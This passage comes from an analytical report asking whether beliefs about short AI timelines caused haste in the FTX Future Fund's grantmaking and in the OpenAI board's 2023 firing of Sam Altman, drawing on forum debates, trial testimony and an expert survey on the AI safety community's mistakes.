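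The team had so much to give away and so few staff that it judged its methods partly by how much staff time they took. It preferred regranting to the open call partly because regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar. This concern about staff time is hard to separate from the wish to run tests, since a fund needs methods that can handle huge sums only if it expects to have huge sums.

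There is much less evidence that short AI timelines made the fund decide quickly. Work on artificial intelligence received $20 million of the $132 million, about 15%, compared with $30 million for preventing pandemics and recovering from catastrophes. The fund didn't publish decision times by subject, but it used the same procedures for every subject. Its own example of a grant where speed mattered was in biosecurity. A regrantor wanted to pay a law student, Braden Leach, to work on policy against biological weapons. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours because a law firm was waiting for his answer to a job offer.

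Beckstead's timelines weren't especially short either. When the FTX Future Fund announced a prize competition about the future of AI in September 2022, he put the chance of AGI at 20% by January 2043 and 60% by 2100. He couldn't rule it out within five to ten years, but no argument had persuaded him to expect it that soon. If the 20% is spread evenly over about 20 years, the chance of AGI arriving during three months of extra checking is only about 0.25%. These were his own estimates, and others on the team may have had shorter timelines.

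Beckstead also didn't rush every decision. When a critic suggested hiring someone to give feedback to rejected applicants, he replied that early hires shape an organisation's culture and that he wanted to make those decisions "slowly and deliberately". Someone who expected short timelines might still hire slowly, since a bad hire is hard to undo, but a shortage of staff explains his answer at least as well as a shortage of time does.

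The clearest argument from timelines came from a reader who defended the fund in a comment on an essay by the blogger Trevor Klee. The reader wrote that people with short timelines "*need* to get money out of the door", even if they waste some of it. The comment shows that people in the fund's audience thought this way, but the reader doesn't claim to have worked at the fund.

### Did the fund make bad grants because it was fast?

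By spring 2022 some effective altruists were worried about free spending. Beckstead (2022) answered them on 10 May in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*. He called the concern about spending too quickly with too little oversight reasonable, but denied that the fund approved grants on a whim. Typically, a staff member or regrantor recommended a grant, a staff member screened it for red flags, a second staff member endorsed it, and someone gave independent final approval. Technical experts also reviewed it where relevant. The team had spent about three months designing and testing the regranting programme, with much of that time spent looking for ways it could do harm.

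This account comes from a man defending his own fund, but figures from the open call support some of it. First reviewers scored about 20% of the applications at least six out of ten, and the fund rejected more than four in five of those.

The first reading must have been quick, though. Beckstead wrote that two people reviewed every application, which makes at least 3,400 reviews. If the four staff and a dozen outside advisers had shared them equally over ten working days, each would have done about 21 a day. The team could reject most applications quickly because they had so little to do with the fund's aims. A hasty reader was probably more likely to miss a good project than to fund a bad one.

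The danger was greater in regranting, because the staff looked mainly for harm and left much of the judgement about a project's merits to the regrantor. The fund also paid regrantors partly for the volume of grants they made, which could have encouraged careless ones, though more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring so much. That leaves about $6 million, less than 5% of the fund's total, that it might not have given otherwise. A slower review might have stopped some of those grants, but it would also have defeated the programme's purpose of using knowledge that the staff didn't have.

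Checking every grant for longer would have been a poor use of time. Ten more hours on each of the 119 grants under $50,000 would have taken the staff 1,190 hours, or about 30 working weeks, to check $2 million of funding. Ten more hours on each of the 41 grants and investments of $500,000 or more would have taken about ten weeks, to check $109 million. So if the fund checked too little, the largest grants are the first place to look, though it is mostly unknown how quickly the fund made them.

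The fund arguably postponed one important check on its assumptions about AI. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates about AI, because it thought others had not examined its assumptions well enough. By its own account, it had already spent tens of millions of dollars in the area. The team strongly suspected that either AI was a sideshow, it deserved even more attention, or they were focusing on the wrong parts of the problem. A slower funder might have paid for this scrutiny first. But Beckstead was relying on long reports Open Philanthropy had published over several years, so a few more months might not have changed his mind.

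Critics seldom named a grant that went wrong because of haste. In the discussion under Beckstead's post, Bankman-Fried said he was confused about where the alarm over "specific, unspecified grants" came from. Wildeford had already given one answer, that people find it hard to criticise grants they can't see.

### Easy money

Another complaint was that the fund changed how effective altruists behaved. Klee (2022) made it most directly in *The FTX Future Fund needs to slow its charitable spending way down*, published on 30 September 2022, six weeks before FTX collapsed. Klee, who was developing a drug for autoimmune disease in cats, admired the fund's aims but had noticed that effective altruism was becoming a good way to get a lot of money. He asked the fund to cut its giving drastically until it had a better idea of how to spend wisely.

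Klee's examples were the AI prizes and a programme in which Clearer Thinking, led by Spencer Greenberg, was choosing projects to fund with the Future Fund's money. Prizes also went to people who accurately forecast which projects it would choose. Klee feared that effective altruists, who had once expected to give money, would come to expect to receive it. He asked why a young person would choose to earn $40,000 negotiating the price of mosquito nets if they could win $500,000 for an essay.

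Greenberg replied that Klee had misdescribed several projects and unfairly implied that some applicants were grifters. An organizer of the forecasting competition argued that a funder with no bad-looking projects is far too cautious, because the best bets often look odd. Klee answered that failing at an ambitious project is different from committing fraud. He wrote that the funder would be to blame if a grantee turned out to be another Bernie Madoff.

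Klee was worried about how much the fund gave away in total, which is separate from how long it took to decide on each grant. If the team had spent six weeks on every application and still given away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, students would have seen the same prizes and salaries. Slower decisions alone probably wouldn't have prevented the cultural harm he described, though spending less each year might have prevented some of it.

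Rejected applicants are a partial exception. Tee, a commenter who advised leaders in the movement, reported that many people were struggling to understand how the fund made its choices, and that it gave no feedback. Beckstead agreed that this could be frustrating, but said that giving feedback on 1,700 applications would take too much time from other work, including making timely decisions. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, doubted that a team unable to give feedback on thousands of applications could judge them well in two weeks. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought people underestimated how much time feedback would take, and said he would rather have a 20% chance of a grant without feedback than a 10% chance with it. Another commenter, Khorton, pointed out that picking a reason from a prepared list would take much less time than Wiblin assumed, and Wiblin accepted that this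 would probably be fine. The fund could have done that without slowing down much.

The fund hoped to change the culture of effective altruism by making effective altruists more ambitious and more inclined to act. In June it quoted a regrantor who felt much less complacent about the world. People who liked the new attitude and people who feared opportunists may have been describing the same change.

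It is less clear how much of this change the fund caused. In May, Beckstead wrote that the fund had not funded much community building and was not the main source of the spending people complained about. Five weeks later, the fund listed $34 million for effective altruism, more than for any other area. He had said such grants were very recent, and some of the $34 million may have come after his post or paid for other kinds of work. Still, anyone who read only his reassurance would have underestimated the fund's influence.

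### One source of money

The fund's launch announcement named Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as major contributors alongside Bankman-Fried. All three were senior figures at FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so if the companies failed, the fund would lose all four sources of money at once.

On 13 May 2022, Wildeford commented on Beckstead's post to ask whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name. He liked FTX and was grateful for the fund, but he thought a scandal at the company could cause a backlash against effective altruism, deserved or not. Nobody answered. Bankman-Fried, the fund's donor, had replied to an earlier comment by Wildeford in the same thread within an hour and a half, so he was at least reading the discussion.

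A user called ofer recorded that on 22 September, before FTX collapsed, Wildeford's question had 21 points from readers' votes and stood eighth of 16 top-level comments. After the collapse it looked like one of the best questions in the thread, and a later copy shows it with 114 points. Wildeford deserves credit for giving a warning without the benefit of hindsight, but he was warning about reputation. He did not predict fraud or say that grantees might lose their money.

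FTX's collapse also makes Klee's essay look more prophetic than it should. He worried that a grantee might be a crook, but it was the donor who committed fraud. When a reader later asked what he thought of the essay, he joked that "FTX was spending money like they stole it" and said he stood by it even more. The collapse is very weak evidence for his claim that fast giving attracts opportunists, and part of his added confidence may be outcome bias.

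Defenders of the movement say that professional investors and journalists missed the fraud too. In the forum discussion *How could we have avoided this*, a commenter cites a figure from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that in early 2022 about 40 forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 1% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. This is a strong reply to the claim that Beckstead's team should obviously have seen the fraud, since investors had their own money at risk and many had more practice at examining companies. However, someone in the same discussion had small suspicions, investigated a little and found no good way to act on them. A system for reporting concerns might have helped that person, but longer reviews of grant applications would not have, because they would have examined the applicants rather than FTX.

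The defence works less well against the complaint about dependence, because people could see that risk without suspecting fraud. Investors usually own shares in several companies, which limits their losses if they miss a fraud at one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of several donors has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. A charity that relies on one of them has a 1% chance of losing all its income. If it gets a quarter of its income from each of four donors, and they fail independently, its expected loss is the same, but its chance of losing everything falls to one in 100 million.

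Real donors are not so independent. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but in November 2022 it said its capital had fallen over the past year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. Charities also can't find new billionaire donors at will, but they could have hired more slowly, kept larger reserves or asked for money in advance.

Securing the money in advance would have helped only up to a point. *Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag* argues that a pledge doesn't count for much until the money has left the donor's control, and notes that Open Philanthropy would still have billions of dollars to give if Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, went bankrupt. Such an endowment would have protected the fund against an ordinary business failure. But FTX's money came partly from stolen deposits, so the customers would have had a moral claim to an endowment, and possibly a legal one.

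The fund would have depended just as much on Bankman-Fried if it had made grants more slowly. Slower grantmaking might have reduced the damage, but only by luck. FTX collapsed about eight and a half months after the fund opened, so a team that spent its first nine months planning would have left no grantees waiting for promised money. If FTX had survived until 2025, the same caution would only have delayed the problem, and by then more people might have built their careers on the fund's promises. Slower payments would also have left more of the promised money unpaid when FTX failed.

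### After the collapse

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Ramakrishnan and Avital Balwit, who had joined the team that year, announced their resignation on the EA Forum in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). They said they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the businesses that had funded the grants. The post is stamped 2:04 am on 11 November. If that is Universal Time, it was still the evening of 10 November in California, which would explain why Reynolds and the Reuters account give different dates.

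Some grantees never got their promised money, and many who had been paid tried not to spend what was left, in case FTX's creditors asked for it back or because it seemed wrong to keep it. *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, published on Aceso Under Glass, is by a grantee who had received two grants worth $33,000 in the summer of 2022. The essay distinguishes money already spent or earned as salary from money still in the bank. According to the EA Forum's summary, people who can give up the unspent part without great hardship have a strong obligation to do so.

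Beckstead added a note to the AI prize announcement saying the fund would very probably never pay the prizes. The competition had been open for seven weeks, and some people had already started their entries. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller contest in its place, with $225,000 for six winners, and accepted work published since the original announcement.

The effects spread to people who had never applied to the fund. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to what it called longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future and included AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. It expected the pause to last about a month, during which it would honour existing commitments and still make some urgent grants, mostly small ones. It also expected to fund a smaller share of applications, because the Future Fund's grantees would now be competing for the same money.

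One commenter suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of their grants they were most excited about and starting from those. Another thought that FTX's support didn't prove a project was good, and that three months of money to wind down might be better for some projects than another year of funding. Both wanted the next funder to sort the good grants from the bad, which the Future Fund had barely begun to do.

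Even the final total is uncertain. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) reports that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million, but that includes giving outside the Future Fund. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry puts the fund's grants at around $100 million. The fund itself had reported a higher figure by June, but that included investments and perhaps commitments it never paid.

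The team had planned to review the regranting programme more systematically after the trial ended in the autumn, and to estimate the cost-effectiveness of all its grants. In June it thought few regrants looked wasteful, but said it was too early to tell. FTX collapsed weeks after the trial was due to end, and nobody appears to have published a systematic evaluation of what the grants achieved. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to…*, a forum post, says there was still no full review of the movement's part in the affair after Bankman-Fried's sentencing in 2024.

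In June 2022, a commenter suggested that the fund compare applications that just passed its threshold with those that just missed it, looking at both groups a few years later. Someone with access to the fund's files could still attempt this. If the two groups did about equally well, the fund's choices near the threshold made little difference. But FTX's collapse makes the comparison hard to interpret, because a project that failed in 2023 may have been a bad choice or may have lost its money halfway through.

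## What sworn testimony shows about the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board gave the public one short statement when it fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Most of what outsiders know about its reasons came out later, first in a review that the company commissioned and then in testimony for Musk's lawsuit.

### The first explanations

The directors said Altman's lack of candour was "hindering" the board's ability to do its job, as Fortune (2023) reported. They gave no examples, so people guessed at the reason. Some thought the board had discovered a safety emergency, some repeated a rumour that OpenAI's researchers had made a frightening breakthrough, and others suspected a coup by effective altruists.

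The emergency or the breakthrough would have fitted the urgency explanation, because a board that thinks dangerous AI is close has an obvious reason to act within days. A coup would instead suggest that the board hurried for tactical reasons. Altman's side may have helped spread the idea of a coup. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

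Brockman chaired the board but hadn't known about the plan to fire Altman, and he resigned in protest. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recounts that hundreds of employees signed an open letter asking for both men back, and that Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion, publicly supported Altman. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, tried to rehire Altman. By the time Altman returned, D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted against him to keep a seat.

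### What OpenAI's own review found

Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review of the firing. OpenAI (2023) announced in December that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but kept the report private.

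WilmerHale found that the board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, "the pace of development" and OpenAI's finances as reasons. It also found that the board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning the people most affected, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. WilmerHale concluded that they had the authority to remove him, but that his conduct did not oblige them to. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

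OpenAI had rehired Altman before it commissioned the review, and a company that sells AI products would rather not announce that its board had thought them unsafe. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her biggest worry about the affair was that WilmerHale had not, in her view, told the public what really happened, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis is hardly neutral either, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

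Some of WilmerHale's findings are more credible because they were awkward for OpenAI, which had just reinstated Altman. The firm concluded that the board's statement of 17 November gave its real reasons for firing him, so the directors did believe he was not candid with them. The board's claim in the same statement that it followed a "deliberative review process" is harder to accept, because it made no full inquiry and never heard Altman's side.

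The finding about the pace of development concerns why the board wanted Altman gone, but the urgency explanation also has to account for why it acted so fast. A director could fire a chief executive because she distrusted him, and skip the inquiry because she thought AGI was three years away. OpenAI's summary is good evidence against a safety emergency or a breakthrough, but it gives no reason for the abridged timeframe, so it doesn't answer the second of the four questions, whether beliefs about AI made the process short.

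### Sutskever's memo

On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever on video in San Francisco. The transcript is more than 350 pages long, but only excerpts are public. One excerpt ends just after Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asks why the board agreed to resign and bring Altman back.

Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He wouldn't call this planning, because for most of that time removing him had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Six directors remained, including Altman and Brockman, so a majority required the votes of all four others.

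Sutskever took his concerns to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, the independent directors. One or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots, though he couldn't remember when. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, which the lawyers at the deposition argued over because Musk's side had never received it.

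Ilya Sutskever testified that he sent his memo about Altman using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. When Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lawyer, asked why he hadn't shown it to Altman, Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever checked very little of what she told him. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated something she had said about Brockman's departure from an earlier job, without asking Brockman. He suggested in the memo that the directors might want to speak to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but didn't know whether they had. He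 answered "It didn't occur to me" when OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked why he had not spoken to the people he named.

One of the memo's examples involved the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about the DSB, the internal board that reviews the safety of new models. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He told Eddy that he didn't know whether the model had been reviewed, and that he now realised he hadn't known whether Altman was for or against a review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

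WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is hard to apply to this example, because the lie alleged in the memo was about a safety check. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about how non-profits should run themselves. He said OpenAI's board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told people that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume their version of the facts.

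### "Rushed", and why

Towards the end of the deposition, Eddy asked Sutskever to assess the process, and he blamed the rush on the board's inexperience "in board matters". Nobody else involved in the decision is known to have explained the haste so directly.

Sutskever had a large stake in OpenAI, whose lawyer was questioning him. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified at the trial that his share was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the following May. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. His answer may have suited OpenAI, which had no reason to want a jury to hear that its directors had feared its technology. It also suited Sutskever, because it spread the blame across the whole board when part of the problem was a memo he had not checked.

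Sutskever's own conduct supports his answer, though. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and a phone call to Lightcap would have taken a few minutes. He said that he had "fully believed" Murati, and didn't say that he had run out of time to call. He deferred to her, and he might have done the same with another six months.

### What the other witnesses said

The jury heard recorded testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley in the second week of the trial, in early May 2026. Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and Altman the next day.

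Toner said the decision began with Sutskever telling her about his concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes her as saying that the directors talked of "a pattern of behavior" and had "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and said this hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board not knowing much. Robertson and colleagues note that she had already given part of this account on a podcast in 2024, before the trial.

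Zilis gave a similar account of ChatGPT, saying the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" that the company released it without telling them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year before the firing, so this grievance was about as old as Sutskever's.

Toner's account makes the board's motive clearer but doesn't explain why it acted so quickly. Unlike an emergency, which usually begins on a particular day, a pattern of behaviour builds up slowly, so it gives a board a reason to remove someone but not a reason to do it at a particular time.

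McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She also blamed Altman's behaviour for repeated crises. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. In her account, other people at the company had begun to copy him. The jury heard that he had encouraged a "toxic culture of lying", according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026).

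McCauley also made the remark that comes closest to the urgency explanation. She said there were growing doubts about whether the non-profit board was really overseeing OpenAI's business, at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". The Mendocino Voice's reporter added "for AI safety" in brackets after "the stakes", which is probably what she meant.

Murati criticised both Altman and the board. She said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos". But she had wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors to give fuller reasons for removing him, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. She said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

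This is surprising, because Murati supplied most of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She may have wanted the board to restrain Altman, or she may have changed her mind when the company started to collapse. By the time she testified, she had founded an AI company and knew that the firing had failed, so her memory of what she had wanted beforehand isn't entirely reliable. She still believed the complaints about Altman, however, and testified that he went on telling people what they wanted to hear after he came back.

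Altman denied in court that he had fostered a toxic culture of lying and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quartz reports that he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming.

Altman and Murati disagree about his honesty, but they agree that the board explained the firing badly. WilmerHale's findings support that criticism, since the directors told nobody important in advance and never gave Altman a chance to respond. A jury would have had to choose between witnesses to decide whether he lied, but the board's poor preparation is much less disputed.

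### The merger talks with Anthropic

Sutskever testified that the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership within a day or two of the firing. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal, and he thought this was on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

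The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were much more supportive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

OpenAI's lawyer used her questions to point out that Toner and Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, had both been associated with Open Philanthropy. Sutskever recalled that an article Toner published in October 2023 praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board.

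The merger talks are better evidence of insularity than of an EA coup, though anyone who believes in a coup will find them suggestive. When the directors needed a rescue plan, they considered a company run by people from the same small circle. But the talks came after the firing, and nothing in Sutskever's account suggests that the directors had arranged a merger beforehand. If they had, they would presumably have discovered the practical obstacles earlier. The decision to fire Altman also depended on Sutskever, who brought the complaint to Toner and opposed the merger.

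On the first weekend after the firing, the board discussed giving OpenAI's leadership to a competitor, which also suggests that it had prepared little. A company with a succession plan doesn't usually need to have that discussion so soon.

### How the lawsuit ended

No court has ruled on any of this evidence, and the jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI answered only the questions about the time limit. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the court's decision that the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment were "dismissed as untimely".

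Even a ruling on the merits of Musk's claims would have settled little about the firing, because the case was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable mission. At the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer asked why the board's process was relevant to the case.

Musk said he would appeal, but he first needed a final judgment, and other parts of the case were still open. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) suggests that he had already appealed. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, he asked the judge on 19 May for a separate judgment on the claims he had lost. As of some time after 10 August, she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. MLex (2026) reported on 1 July that she had appointed a mediator for the unresolved claims. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó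 para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. His companies' separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas is due for trial in March 2027.

### Was the process short?

Whether urgency was to blame depends on which part of the process a critic means. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and the complaints about ChatGPT were about as old, so the motive was not a sudden impulse.

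The inquiry was short by comparison. It consisted largely of the directors discussing one executive's screenshots, which another executive had arranged in a memo. It isn't clear how many days or weeks this took, but Sutskever and WilmerHale both thought the process was too hurried.

The directors seem to have spent hardly any time preparing for the aftermath. They didn't warn Microsoft or the staff, and Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". He told the court that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and didn't know at first about Microsoft's offer to take in Altman, Brockman and other staff.

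On the first of the four questions, the inquiry and the preparation were hasty, but the underlying concern was not. A critic who blames haste should therefore explain why people who had been worried for a year did so little investigation and even less preparation.

### Why the directors hurried

Secrecy explains a good deal. Sutskever feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear, and each extra interview would have given somebody a chance to warn him. Besides Brockman, the lawyers asked about six people whom Sutskever hadn't consulted: Lightcap, Kwon, McGrew, Ryder, Peter Welinder and Diane Yoon. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 10% chance of telling Altman, independently of the others. The chance that he would have found out is

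1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

If each person interviewed had only a 3% chance of telling Altman, the chance of a leak falls to about 17%. Directors who thought a leak would ruin their plan could reasonably have skipped some of these interviews, even if they didn't expect AGI until 2070.

The majority against Altman was also fragile. If Toner had left the board over her article, the three remaining opponents would still have outnumbered Altman and Brockman, but one new director friendly to Altman would have tied the board at three to three. That risk might have hurried the others. Sutskever confirmed that he had waited for a favourable board, but no witness says in the public testimony that the directors chose 17 November because they feared losing their majority.

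Tactical haste can't fully explain why the directors said so little about their reasons. They could have written a fuller account before the vote without telling anyone else, then published it the same afternoon. They could have phoned Nadella right after the vote and told him more than they put in the statement. Once Altman knew he had been fired, they no longer needed to hide the decision from him, yet Murati was still pressing them for reasons. The directors may have worried about being sued or about exposing Murati as a source, but inexperience is a simpler explanation for their silence.

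There is very little direct evidence that beliefs about AI timelines hurried the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all attributed the firing to Altman's behaviour, and Sutskever gave a reason for the rush other than AI timelines. The available evidence therefore doesn't support the urgency explanation on the second question.

### What more time might have revealed

The directors were about to put Murati in charge, and much of their evidence came from her. If she already wanted Altman to stay, one frank conversation might have shown them that she would not support the firing. She may not have told them so, however, because she had been discussing his removal with Sutskever.

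Interviews with the others might have exposed errors in the memo. Kwon could have told the directors what he had said about the safety review, and Lightcap could have confirmed or denied the story about Y Combinator. But finding some errors might not have saved Altman. Toner and McCauley had themselves seen the board learn things late, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Even Murati, who wanted Altman back, agreed that he was sometimes deceptive.

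A slower process would therefore have been more likely to change how the board removed Altman than what it thought of him. The directors might have prepared a longer statement, found a successor who supported them and gotten some idea of what Microsoft would do. They might also have decided that they couldn't win and settled for limits on his authority. They should have asked how the staff would react, even if the revolt seems predictable only in hindsight.

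Because the directors were unprepared, they probably lost some of the oversight they had wanted. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new board members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. At the end of 2024 she learned that the company would dissolve her team.

### The best remaining case for urgency

The best argument for blaming urgency starts with McCauley's remark about the stakes. If the directors expected AI to become much more powerful within a few years, they had a strong reason to care who ran OpenAI during those years. Their majority also might not last. A board with the same doubts about the head of a company where less was at stake could have waited for another opportunity.

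Short timelines could have made the directors less willing to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a majority willing to remove Altman has a 20% chance of forming in any given year. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years has a 99% chance of seeing another such majority before then (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99). Someone who expects it in four years has only a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59), and so has much more to lose by not acting while the current majority lasts. On this account, the directors moved quickly because they needed secrecy, but their beliefs about AI made them unwilling to give up their chance.

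What the directors said gives some support to this. At the trial, Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He also recalled a meeting after the firing in which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner answering that it would be consistent. Someone who says this is putting the mission far above the company, and may be more willing than most directors to accept the damage from a badly prepared decision. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

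None of these remarks includes a date, however. Toner could have given the same answer if she thought AGI was forty years away, and so could anyone who cared more about OpenAI's mission than its survival. McCauley did talk about the future, but as a reason to worry about weak oversight. She didn't say that the rising stakes had led the board to skip an interview or a phone call. If board members believed this was their last good chance to remove Altman, that would also have been a reason to prepare more thoroughly, because they wouldn't get another if they failed.

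Messages between the directors in October and November 2023 could change this assessment. If one of them wrote that there was no time to question Kwon because AGI was close, the case for blaming urgency would be much stronger. For now, the most direct evidence is Sutskever's answer to Eddy. When she asked him why the board had rushed, he blamed its inexperience and did not say that it thought time was short. He was open about his beliefs about AGI, having written about the possibility of waking up to it as early as 2017 and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

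## What insiders blame instead: insularity, deference and inexperience in governance

Sutskever blamed the OpenAI board's rush on its inexperience. Other people who work on AI safety also tend to blame the movement's past mistakes on something other than urgency. They complain that it is insular, that its members copy their leaders and that it runs its organisations badly. Some also think it wants too much power.

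### What 17 experts named as mistakes

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. He sorted the answers into themes, and some experts raised more than one theme.

| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
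| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring to a few leaders | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |

None of these themes is urgency, and the most common complaint is nearly its opposite. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind objected to long, detailed arguments that weren't based on experiments. His example was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns that an AI trained with rewards will come to pursue the reward itself. Turner thinks this may happen with some systems, but that nothing about the training makes it inevitable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the early theorists because they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Neither suggested that anyone had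 skipped experiments to save time.

The five experts who regretted the leading companies were criticising the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the decisions in this report. They complained that the companies sped up the race to AGI, and that complaint would apply even if the founders had deliberated for years. Daniel Filan asked what people would think if climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have been good on balance, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and got politicians interested.

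If McLean had chosen his 17 experts at random, the fact that none of them named urgency would nearly rule it out as a common answer in the field, though not as a minority view. If a fifth of the field would name urgency in answer to his question, the chance that none of 17 people would do so is 0.8¹⁷, or about 2%. If only one person in twenty would name it, the chance is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%.

But McLean warns that his sample may not represent the movement. He looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds who were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, although several experts criticised it. His counts are also minimums, because not every theme came up in every interview. Everyone he approached took the danger from AI at least somewhat seriously. People who think time is short may not list hurrying as a mistake, because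 it seems sensible to them.

McLean's summary of the mistakes doesn't mention the Future Fund or Altman's firing, although FTX had collapsed before his first interview and at least five interviews took place after the firing. The experts talked mostly about research and strategy, so their silence is modest evidence that insiders don't see urgency as the movement's main failing, and almost no evidence about why OpenAI's board acted as it did.

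### A plan that assumed there was little time

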